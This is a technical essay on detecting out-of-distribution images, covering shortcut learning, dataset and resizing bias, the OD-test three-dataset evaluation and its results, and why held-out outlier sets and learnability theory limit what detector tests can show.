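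Networks can still tell larger and more varied collections apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, took a million training images from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets from a single collection. Networks could memorise small training samples from these sets perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, so YFCC, CC and DataComp must differ systematically.

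Which features the networks used is less certain. Liu and He believe the networks relied partly on the images' content. Accuracy stayed at 75% or higher when they added noise or blur to all the images, and was still 68% when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They also froze a network trained to identify which of six collections an image came from, and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 34.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so learning to identify collections had taught the network something about objects.

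Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that most of the accuracy comes from image resolution. The three collections contain images of different original sizes, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels before training. Enlarging a small image leaves different traces from shrinking a large one, and noise or blur does not necessarily remove these traces.

In the clearest test, three networks trained on the real photographs classified 1,000 computer-generated textures that depict nothing. When the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the most common answer was CC, to which the networks assigned between 493 and 571 of the 1,000. The textures are a third dataset, and the small ones share only their resolution with DataComp,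 but that was enough for the networks to assign most of them to it.

Two further tests support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual size, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. This makes the resizing traces more alike, but it also destroys fine detail. They then trained networks only on the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, and accuracy reached about 89%. However, these difference images still contain the outlines of objects, so they retain some of the content.

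To measure differences in content alone, they grouped the photographs using features from DINOv2, a network whose training makes it fairly insensitive to resizing. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. But grouping finds only the most prominent divisions in the data. A linear classifier given the same features and the collection labels reached 67%, so smaller differences remain, and some of them could be in content. Liu and He's networks probably used both content and resizing traces. A detector that relies on either can miss unseen outliers that share it with the source.

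Resizing has already caused this failure in detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and on OpenImages, whose photographs they had to shrink to the size of CIFAR-10's. They warn that using a different interpolation method from the one used for CIFAR-10 would be a serious mistake. If the methods differ, the binary classifier reaches 100% accuracy on the training data by detecting the interpolation method, and what it learns does not carry over to any of the other outlier sets. Testing it only on photographs from these two sources would not reveal the problem.

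A plain difference in subject can have nearly the same effect. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used pictures of house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, a binary classifier rejected new house numbers with an FPR95 of 0%. It accepted 77% of CIFAR-100 images, 96% of classroom photographs and all uniform noise, but only 6% of smoothed noise. They attribute the uneven results to how easy the training task was, and suggest that the classifier detected only outliers that share some characteristic feature with house numbers.

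The background of an image can also reveal which dataset it came from. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition datasets that used only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image. The bias was much stronger in datasets photographed under controlled conditions than in those gathered from the web. A developer who photographs all the source data with one camera in one room, then downloads the outliers, creates a similar shortcut.

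### Confidence far from the training data

A shortcut can also give unseen outliers a higher score than the source data. Suppose some red squares in the toy case are twice as red as any training picture, so their colour is 6 instead of 3. At k = 0.5 their log odds are 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 5 for an ordinary red circle. The AUROC for these squares would be 0%, and raising the threshold would reject the source pictures before it rejected the squares.

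The toy detector is a linear function, so its log odds keep rising as pictures get redder. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU detector also assigns almost all its probability to one class once an input is scaled up far enough. There are usually no training data that far out, so whether that class is "source" or "outlier" depends on how the network happens to extend the rule it learned near the data.

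Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues contrast with ReLU networks, don't do this. They add up bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the network gives each class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues consider it an important open problem to prove something similar for a class of neural networks.

Photographs seldom become unfamiliar by having all their pixel values multiplied, and more realistic changes can have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The more the inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to a single constant, roughly the one that would minimise the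 training loss if predictions could not depend on the input. The researchers attribute this to the network's later layers, which they say respond mainly to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces a weak response, so the fixed terms added at each layer dominate the output.

For a binary detector, that constant is the share of source inputs in the training data. With equal numbers of source inputs and outliers, the constant is 50%, and a threshold somewhat above that would reject any input for which the network outputs the constant. With nine source inputs for every outlier, the constant is 90%, so a 50% threshold would accept all such inputs.

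The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis keeps it within a fixed distance of zero. The drift towards a constant doesn't necessarily help with shortcuts either. It happens when an input produces little response in the network, and the network's response to colour is as strong for a red square as for a red circle. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs altered on purpose to mislead the network, and they cannot yet fully explain when the drift occurs.

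### Regularisation, early stopping and more samples

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss to help a classifier work better on new data. In the toy case, the penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion. If it holds k at 0.1, the probability of "source" falls to 73% for a red circle and 69% for a red square, so the detector is less confident but still accepts both.

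Hein and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks because it is known to reduce overconfidence, but their ordinary CIFAR-10 network still averaged 80% confidence on images of house numbers. Shah and colleagues found that neither this kind of penalty on large weights nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, stopped networks from relying on the simplest feature. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help them use the complex features, and neither did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors.

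Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling. It also limits confidence, because k has less time to grow. But the toy detector accepts red squares from the first step, so it has this fault no matter when training stops. In a deep network, early stopping might even increase the reliance on easy features, because the network has less time to learn harder ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learn smooth, slowly varying functions first and finer detail later.

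More samples of the same outliers can help in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. In their theory, a network trained on N examples chooses the rule p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L. A complex feature that predicts better has a larger L and a smaller D, and the network should switch to it when

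N > (L_complex − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_complex)

For example, if the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. If the shortcut already predicts perfectly, the complex rule saves nothing, so adding data never causes a switch. This is true of the red circles and blue squares, and of two image sets that differ in their interpolation method.

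Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small pattern at the edge of the image. They report that the networks switched features as the amount of data changed, in the order the theory predicts. A switch can require a lot of data, though. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, even though the same sample was large enough for them to learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent.

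More data can also make a detector worse. The edge patterns in Marty and colleagues' images were complicated but highly predictive, and a network has to memorise many of them before they become useful. According to the theory, a network with a moderate amount of data relies on the shape of the digit, while one with much more data switches to the edge patterns, which may fail in a new setting. A network could switch to faint processing traces in the same way. Liu and He found that networks became better at identifying which collection an image came from as the training sets grew, and took this as a sign that the networks were learning general patterns in the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that the networks were instead learning each collection's distribution of resolutions more exactly.

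The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcut from the data, such as by processing the source images and the outliers in exactly the same way. This works only for shortcuts the developer knows about, and the network may then use the next easiest feature. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, no single cut could separate the classes. One coordinate had five slabs and the others had seven, and the networks used only the one with five.

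## The three-dataset test and its results

A developer can expose this fault by testing a detector on outliers that were not used to fit it. Shafaei and colleagues made this a fixed procedure called OD-test and used it to evaluate more than a dozen kinds of detector, including the plain binary classifier.

### How OD-test works

The test needs a source dataset, split into training, validation and test parts, and a pool of outlier sets. It has four steps.

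1. Use the training part of D_s to build a family of reject functions. The members usually share one trained network and differ only in a few numbers, such as a threshold.
2. Take one outlier set from the pool as D_v. Choose the member of the family that best separates the validation part of D_s from D_v.
3. Take a different outlier set as D_t. Without changing the chosen reject function, measure its accuracy on the test part of D_s and on D_t.
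4. Repeat step 3 for every remaining outlier set, then go back to step 2 with a new D_v. The detector's score for D_s is the average of all the accuracies from step 3.

Using D_v again in step 3 would make this an ordinary two-dataset evaluation. Shafaei and colleagues compare D_t to the test set in supervised learning and D_v to the validation set, whose score is not of interest in itself.

One example is the softmax threshold with CIFAR-10 as the source. In step 1, the developer trains a network on 40,000 photographs to name the ten classes. The family consists of every rule of the form "reject if the highest class probability is below τ", so τ is the only number to choose. In step 2, if D_v is uniform noise, the network classifies 10,000 other photographs and 10,000 noise images, and the developer picks the τ that correctly accepts or rejects the most images, say 0.7. In step 3, if D_t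 is MNIST, the network classifies 10,000 new photographs and 10,000 digits. If its highest class probability is at least 0.7 on 94% of the photographs and below 0.7 on 60% of the digits, the accuracy is 77%. The developer then uses the same τ for the next D_t, even if a different value would work better.

For the binary classifier, the family contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights, so step 1 rules out none of them and step 2 alone selects the function. Shafaei and colleagues added a layer with a single output to a standard image network and trained it with the cross-entropy loss to output 0 for D_s and 1 for D_v. They used both the training and validation parts of D_s here so that the classifier had access to the same source data as the other methods. The classifier typically reached near-perfect accuracy after a few passes through the data. Step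 3 is the same as for the softmax threshold.

Step 3 measures balanced accuracy. Earlier papers reported several measures, including AUROC and FPR95, and Shafaei and colleagues complain that many claimed the best results on one measure in a narrow setting. Balanced accuracy also requires setting a threshold for each method before testing it on D_t, as deployment does.

### The datasets and networks

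Shafaei, Schmidt and Little list nine kinds of data in *OD-test*, their public code for the experiments. All nine can serve as outliers, and six can also serve as the source.

| Data | Contents | Values per image | Classes | Can be the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | Yes |
| FashionMNIST | Grey pictures of clothes and shoes | 784 | 10 | Yes |
| NotMNIST | Letters A to J in various fonts | 784 | 10 | No |
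| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs | 3,072 | 10 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs | 3,072 | 100 | Yes |
| TinyImagenet | Colour photographs | 12,288 | 200 | Yes |
| STL10 | Colour photographs | 27,648 | 10 | Yes |
| Uniform noise | Random pixels | Any | None | No |
| Gaussian noise | Random pixels, mostly mid-range | Any | None | No |

Shafaei and colleagues resized each outlier set to match the source and removed classes that appeared in both. CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, for example, have nine classes in common.

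This left 46 pairs of a source and an outlier set for two-dataset evaluation, and 308 triplets of D_s, D_v and D_t for OD-test. These counts are consistent with pairing each of the six sources with eight outlier sets, except for two sources that are not paired with each other and so have seven each. That gives 6 × 8 − 2 = 46 pairs and 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308 triplets. The two sources are probably CIFAR-10 and STL10, which share nine of their ten classes.

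Every method that needed an image classifier used the same trained copies of VGG-16 or ResNet-50, two standard networks. The experiments included about 10,000 runs, counting all the variants of each method.

### The binary classifier on a third dataset

The binary classifier was almost perfect on validation data from the two datasets it was trained on. On a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, compared with 50% for guessing.

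The 68% figure overstates how well the classifier detected unseen outliers, because it averages the share of source images accepted and the share of outliers rejected. Shafaei and colleagues do not report these shares separately, but a classifier that was nearly perfect on validation data presumably still accepted nearly all fresh source images. If it accepted all of them, it rejected only 36% of the unseen outliers, since (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%. If it accepted 95% of them, it rejected 41% of the outliers.

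Shafaei and colleagues say that the classifier overfits to the two distributions, D_s and D_v, rather than to the particular images in them. They add that a larger D_v would not solve the problem, because some outliers will always be unlike any in it.

### How the other detectors did

The other methods use D_v more sparingly. Each starts from a score based on the source data and then fits a few parameters to separate D_s from D_v. The last column of the table shows how many parameters each method fits, where K is the number of classes and k is the number of neighbours.

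| Detector | Score for an input | Numbers fitted with D_v |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | Highest class probability | 1 |
| ODIN | Highest class probability, after rescaling the logits and changing the input slightly to raise it | 3 |
| ScoreSVM | Weighted sum of the logits | K + 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | Weighted sum of the distances to the k closest training images | k + 1 |
| Autoencoder | Error of a network that compresses the image and rebuilds it | 2 |
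| PixelCNN++ | Log-likelihood under a model of image density | 1 |
| MC-Dropout | Uncertainty of the average of 7 predictions, each with random units switched off | 1 |
| DeepEnsemble | Uncertainty of the average prediction of 5 separately trained networks | 1 |
| OpenMax | Weighted sum of adjusted class probabilities, including one for "unknown" | K + 2 |
| Binary classifier | Its own output | Tens of millions |

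ODIN, the leading published method at the time, did best on the larger and more varied images, but it still averaged below 80% on them. Shafaei and colleagues report that the methods averaged between 60% and 78% in these settings, and conclude that none was ready for use on high-dimensional images.

Nearest neighbours matched or beat the other methods on small greyscale images. Even a single neighbour, compared pixel by pixel, beat the softmax threshold and DeepEnsemble on average over all sources. On high-dimensional photographs its accuracy fell towards 50%. Comparing images by an autoencoder's compressed representation instead of their pixels made the results worse.

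The autoencoder was close to perfect with MNIST as the source, but its performance fell quickly on more complex images. A network can rebuild an unfamiliar image unusually badly or unusually well, and a blank image, for instance, is easy to rebuild. The reject function therefore uses two fitted numbers, a typical error μ and a threshold τ, and rejects an image when its error e is far from μ in either direction, (e − μ)² > τ.

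PixelCNN++ did worse than the autoencoder on every source, and in some settings worse than guessing. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that its density estimates are reliable only near the training data, which would make them useless for detecting inputs far from it. They had to shrink TinyImagenet and STL10 images to 32 pixels across to train PixelCNN++. Their autoencoder results suggest that shrinking made the task easier, so PixelCNN++ might have done even worse on the full-size images.

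MC-Dropout and DeepEnsemble, the two methods based on disagreement between predictions, did worse than ScoreSVM, which needs only one pass through one network. DeepEnsemble did worse than MC-Dropout, even though it requires training five networks. Shafaei and colleagues suggest that the adversarial training in DeepEnsemble's published recipe may be responsible.

The softmax threshold, ScoreSVM and ODIN all did better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 was the more accurate image classifier. On average, ResNet-50 classified 95% of its training images correctly, compared with 92% for VGG-16. The variety of the source dataset mattered more than image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, but most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100.

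### How freedom in fitting can cause overrating

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) compared each method's average over the 46 pairs with its average over the 308 triplets. They concluded that two-dataset evaluation can be too optimistic and can mislead a developer about which method is best. They also warned that complex models can easily overfit to a task with only two datasets.

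The two evaluations differ in whether the developer fitted the detector on the outlier set used to test it. Harder outliers do not explain the gap between the two averages. For a given source, every outlier set in the pool serves as the test set equally often in both evaluations, so a hard set lowers both averages.

Using a single threshold for different outlier sets can increase a detector's errors. Suppose that a detector's score follows N(0, 1) on source inputs, N(−4, 1) on outlier set A and N(−2, 1) on a harder set B, and that only the threshold remains to be fitted. The best threshold is −2 for separating source inputs from A and −1 for separating them from B.

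| Fitted on | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| A (threshold −2) | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| B (threshold −1) | 92.0% | 84.1% |

Two-dataset evaluation gives an average of 90.9% (from 97.7% and 84.1%), while the three-dataset test gives 82.9% (from 73.9% and 92.0%), so two-dataset evaluation overrates performance by 8 points. This overrating cannot be much worse than the effect of a badly placed threshold, because the threshold does not affect the ranking of inputs. The AUROC on B is 92% whichever set the developer uses.

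The density-ratio classifier from the earlier one-dimensional example also determines which inputs rank as unfamiliar. With N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1) as the two outlier sets, it averages 97.7% in two-dataset evaluation and 48.9% in the three-dataset test.

Newer detectors show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tuned five detectors on different stand-ins for outliers. All five use the internal activations of a trained classifier. The table compares tuning on Gaussian noise with tuning on CIFAR-100 classes left out of the classifier's training. Each figure is the average AUROC over six other outlier sets.

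| Detector | Tuned numbers | Tuned on noise | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN (distance to the nearest training examples) | 1 | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH (removes small activations) | 1 | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| ReAct (caps large activations) | 1 | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| VRA (reshapes activations in three ranges) | 3 | 68.7% | 80.8% |
| PLF (a more general reshaping) | 7 | 67.6% | 80.9% |

KNN looks like the best of the five by a wide margin if the developer tunes on noise, but it leads PLF by less than a point after tuning on left-out classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the detectors with more parameters overfit to the noise. They also found that the ranking of detectors changed depending on which of a public benchmark's outlier sets was chosen.

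Even a single tuned parameter can matter a great deal. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tuning on noise lowered KNN's average AUROC by 11 points and PLF's by only about 2. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much a two-dataset evaluation will overrate a detector.

### What a detector can learn about the training outliers

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, separated the effect of the number of parameters from the effect of the information a detector receives. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five outlier sets, and six kinds of CIFAR-100 classifier with six outlier sets. They fitted each detector twice, once on half of the test outlier set and once on only the other outlier sets in the benchmark. They then scored both fits on the half of the test outlier set that neither had used. Unlike OD-test, which uses one outlier set for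 fitting, the second fit pools several.

The table gives their results as FPR95, so lower is better.

| What they fitted | ImageNet, test set included | ImageNet, test set left out | CIFAR-100, test set included | CIFAR-100, test set left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.7% | 41.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 13 weights on summary scores | 33.0% | 38.8% | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| A weight on every feature | 5.0% | 35.3% | 26.2% | 79.8% |

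The last detector is a linear version of the binary classifier, applied to the features of an already trained network. On ImageNet, it misses one outlier in 20 in the usual evaluation but more than one in three on a new outlier set, where it still does better than a detector with no fitted parameters. On CIFAR-100 the ranking reverses, and the detector that scores best by far in the usual evaluation is the worst of the three on a new outlier set.

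To test the effect of parameter count alone, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and replaced the linear detector with increasingly large networks. Going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised the AUROC on ImageNet's familiar outlier sets from 92.1% to 93.4%, but lowered it on left-out sets from 90.2% to 89.8%. The extra parameters helped slightly, and only with outliers like those used to fit the detector.

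Changing the information given to the detector had a larger effect. Lee and Kang measured each image's distance from each of the classifier's classes and gave these distances to two linear detectors. The first received them in a fixed class order, and the second received them sorted by size, so its input did not show which class an image was near. The usual evaluation overestimated the first detector's AUROC by 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 for the second. The overestimate was larger for the first detector on all 17 classifiers.

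A detector given distances in class order can recognise the subject matter of its training outliers. If those are mostly pictures of plants, it can learn to reject images close to the daisy class, which doesn't help it reject pictures of machinery. A detector given only sorted distances has to use a less specific signal, such as an image being unusually far from every class. When Lee and Kang fitted on only one other outlier set, as OD-test does, the class-order detector's overrating rose to 13.7 points on ImageNet and 25.9 on CIFAR-100.

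For linear detectors they also derived a formula. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of source inputs and outliers, in standard deviations, so that AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the source and the outliers spread equally around their centres, then

d′ (fitted on the test outliers) − d′ (fitted on others) = length × (1 − cos θ)

Here the length is the distance from the centre of the source to the centre of the test outliers, and θ is the angle between the directions of the test and training outliers from the source. The formula reproduces the earlier examples. With outliers at 4 and −4, the length is 4 and the directions are opposite, so cos θ = −1 and the gap is 8. As a result, d′ falls from 4 to −4 and the AUROC from 99.8% to 0.2%. With training outliers at (4, 0) and test outliers at (0, 6), the directions are perpendicular, so the gap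 is 6, d′ falls from 6 to 0 and the AUROC drops to 50%.

On the ImageNet classifiers, the formula ranked 274 combinations of classifier and input in almost the same order as the measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. However, it needs example outliers from more than one set and describes the gap between those sets, so it can't give the angle to outliers that nobody has collected.

Many papers tune a single constant on an outlier set that a benchmark, such as OpenOOD v1.5 by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, designates for tuning. Lee and Kang found that, on average, this caused no overrating on either source, but that tuning the constant separately on each test set inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Their experiments cover only two sources and two kinds of fitting rule, so a more influential constant, such as the number of neighbours in Mondal and colleagues'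 KNN experiments, might behave differently.

### How far to trust the 2018 scores

The original results come from images no larger than 96 pixels on a side and from older methods such as ODIN, which is no longer the leading detector, so the averages are not a sound basis for choosing a detector today. The OD-test procedure does not depend on those results, and others soon adopted it. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used it to test a new detector because existing ones depended on settings tuned with example outliers. The paper reports that the new detector beat the others on OD-test and was at least comparable to them on the conventional test.

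The error bars on the original averages are probably too narrow because the 308 triplets are not independent. They involve only 46 fitted classifiers and six sources, and each classifier appears in six or seven triplets with different test outliers. If triplets that share a classifier always gave the same result, the bars should be about 2.6 times as wide. The fall from near-perfect to 68% is much too large for this to matter, but small differences between methods may be due to chance.

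An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A classifier that accepts all source images could reach 68% by catching 36% of the outliers in every triplet, or by catching every outlier in 111 triplets and none in the other 197. A developer would want to know which, because the second classifier is useless against some outliers. The uneven results of Bitterwolf and colleagues' detector trained on house numbers suggest that real classifiers are closer to the second case.

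Some triplets are easier than the word "unseen" suggests because D_t resembles D_v. The pool contains two kinds of noise, and a classifier trained to reject one may well reject the other for the same reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so when they serve as D_v and D_t they share a collection method and an image size. Shafaei and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can do well merely because of such similarity, so they average over many combinations. This reduces the influence of the easy triplets but does not eliminate it. Triplets are harder when one CIFAR set is the source and the other supplies the unseen outliers, because the classifier cannot use differences in collection method and has to detect unfamiliar objects.

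In many triplets, Shafaei and colleagues resized the images in both outlier sets but not those in the source. A classifier could then have learned to detect traces of resizing in D_v and rejected some D_t images because they had the same traces. If so, 68% overstates how well it would do on outliers already the same size as the source. Their experiments do not show whether this happened.

The choice of pool can reverse the ranking of methods. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied the three-dataset design to chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of lymph node tissue. They used Shafaei and colleagues' code for the methods that both studies covered, yet found the best methods were "almost opposite" to those in the earlier study. A binary classifier had the highest average accuracy, and they recommend it as the default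 for medical images.

Cao and colleagues used a much more limited binary classifier, a logistic regression on the features of a network already trained for diagnosis. To reject unrelated images such as digits or photographs, they also fitted it on three outlier sets at once, and they suspect that this variety explains its success. With fewer sets, the gaps between the four leading methods were wider. Overall, they attribute the reversal to their choice of data and tasks.

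The classifier's high average came from images that were easy to recognise as unsuitable. Cao and colleagues also tested X-rays that showed the right part of the body from the right angle but came from patients with conditions missing from the source data. No method, including the binary classifier, did significantly better than guessing on these images in either of their chest X-ray datasets.

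## Why held-out outliers cannot stand for all unseen inputs

A developer who distrusts a detector's near-perfect score on D_v wants to know how the error varies from one outlier distribution to another. Collecting ten times as many images of the same kind would only give a more exact estimate of the error on D_v.

### Sampling images and sampling outlier sets

Outliers reach a system in two stages. The first determines the source of the images, such as a camera with a cracked lens or a user who uploads receipts, and the second produces individual images from that source. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019), which studies classifiers that must work on new kinds of data, describes the first stage as a draw from a *meta-distribution*, a probability distribution over distributions. Collecting more images from D_v repeats only the second stage.

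The difference matters a great deal for the precision of a test. Suppose that a detector rejects 70% of outliers on average over the meta-distribution, and that its rejection rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between outlier distributions. If a developer estimates the average from k randomly drawn outlier sets with n images each, the variance of the estimate is

(0.30² + 0.12/n) / k

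The 0.12 is the average variance of a single accept-or-reject decision within one set, which is 0.70 − (0.70² + 0.30²).

| Outlier sets | Images per set | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

The spread can be much larger than 30 points. The classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained against images of house numbers rejected 94% of smoothed noise but no uniform noise. If the developer also fitted the detector on the single set in the first two rows, the estimate is too high as well as imprecise.

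Ten images per set are enough to estimate an average over many sets, but too few to judge the detector on any one of them. Theories of learning from several distributions also treat the number of distributions and the number of examples from each as separate requirements. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) requires a minimum for both. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a bound in which the number of examples needed per distribution falls as the number of distributions grows, but never below a fixed minimum. This is an upper bound on error, so a learner might need fewer examples.

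The number of training distributions can also matter more than the number of training images. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) used four image classification benchmarks, each with four kinds of image, and tested classifiers on a kind left out of training. Training on two kinds instead of three, with roughly the same total number of images, lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 57.4%. The task was to name objects, so the size of the drop may not carry over to outlier detection.

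### How many outlier sets a test needs

Because an average can hide complete failures, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, measure the share of distributions on which the error of a classifier h exceeds a threshold τ:

Er(h) = Pr[err_D(h) > τ], with D drawn from the meta-distribution

For a detector, a developer might count an outlier set as a failure if the detector accepts more than 20% of its images. Let f be the share of outlier distributions on which the detector fails. The chance that it passes on n independently drawn sets is then (1 − f)^n. The largest f that n passes leave open at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

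f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Sets drawn, all passed | Share of outlier distributions on which it could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A detector that fails on 31% of outlier distributions therefore has a one in twenty chance of passing eight random sets. The number of images does not appear in the formula. Each set needs enough images to tell a pass from a failure, but even a million per set would not change the 31%. If the detector fails on one of the eight sets, the 31% rises to 47%, and the developer needs 93 sets in total, with no other failures, to get below 5%.

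The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the detector before drawing the sets. Passing is weaker evidence if the same eight sets were used to fit it, because a flexible enough detector can learn to pass any eight. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of distributions a learner needs in that situation depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest group of distributions such that, for every way of dividing the group in two, some available classifier has an error clearly below τ on one part and above τ on the other. When the dimension is large, good results on the distributions used for fitting are little evidence of good results on the next one.

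They prove that the number of distributions needed grows in proportion to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension is 1 if all the distributions are similar enough. In general it can be as large as a constant times d log(1/a), where a is the margin between the two error levels and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that at least one available classifier does reasonably well on every distribution.

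### Why benchmark sets are not a random sample

Developers can't draw outlier sets at random, because nobody has a list of everything that might be fed to an image classifier. Researchers use existing collections instead. Mondal and colleagues describe the usual choice of tuning set as ad hoc and note that it is often tied to a particular source, with MNIST, SVHN and TinyImagenet used for the CIFAR sets, for example, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist used for ImageNet. They add that the tuning sets in the OpenOOD benchmark were selected for favourable properties. The 95% in the calculation depends on random sampling, so it doesn't apply to sets chosen this way. The test might be harder than real use, if its designers favoured near outliers, or it might be easier.

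The experiments of Mondal and colleagues use six OpenOOD test sets for each CIFAR source and five for ImageNet. Even if these sets had been drawn at random, a detector that passed all of them could still fail on 39% of outlier distributions for CIFAR and 45% for ImageNet.

The evidence is even weaker when the outlier sets are related. Suppose that eight outlier sets form four pairs, each from one collection, and that a detector always passes or fails both members of a pair. Eight passes then provide only as much evidence as four independent passes, and the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, rises from 31% to 53%.

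A developer can sample at random from a narrower population. For example, a hospital group could list all its scanner models and types of examination, pick some at random, and test a chest X-ray detector on images from those. The result would apply to the scanners and examinations on that list, but not to a photograph uploaded by mistake. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* concludes that estimates of average error over a meta-distribution (a distribution over distributions) are uninformative with the number of training distributions available in practice, and that some assumption about the test distributions is unavoidable.

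### What an algorithm can learn from source data alone

Learning theory makes the need for assumptions precise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, study algorithms that train only on source data. Leaving aside mistakes in naming the source classes, the error of a reject function when a share α of inputs are outliers is

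(1 − α) × share of source inputs rejected + α × share of outliers accepted

Whether detection is learnable depends on the set of possible pairs of source and outlier distributions, and on the set H of reject functions that the algorithm may choose from. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm, given n source examples, chooses a function whose error is on average within ε(n) of the lowest error in H, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same algorithm and the same ε(n) must work for every pair in the set.

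Fang and colleagues prove that if the set contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any H with at least two different reject functions. This is because source and outliers may overlap. In an extreme case, the outliers have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs. If 10% of inputs are outliers, the best rule accepts everything, and if 90% are outliers, it rejects everything. Its error is 10% in both situations. The training data also look the same in both, however much source data is collected. An algorithm that rejects a share r of inputs exceeds the lowest error by 0.8r in the first situation and by 0.8(1 − r) in the second, so in one of them its error is at least 40 percentage points above the lowest possible.

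The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the region in which it can produce inputs. If the source and the outliers have disjoint supports, a perfect reject function exists. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable in this case if H has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and sets no limit on how many different inputs a rule may accept. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification, and neural networks of a fixed size normally have one.

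"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" shows that, for fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR images. But learnability describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee good detection after training on 50,000 photographs.

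### A proof with a tiny gap

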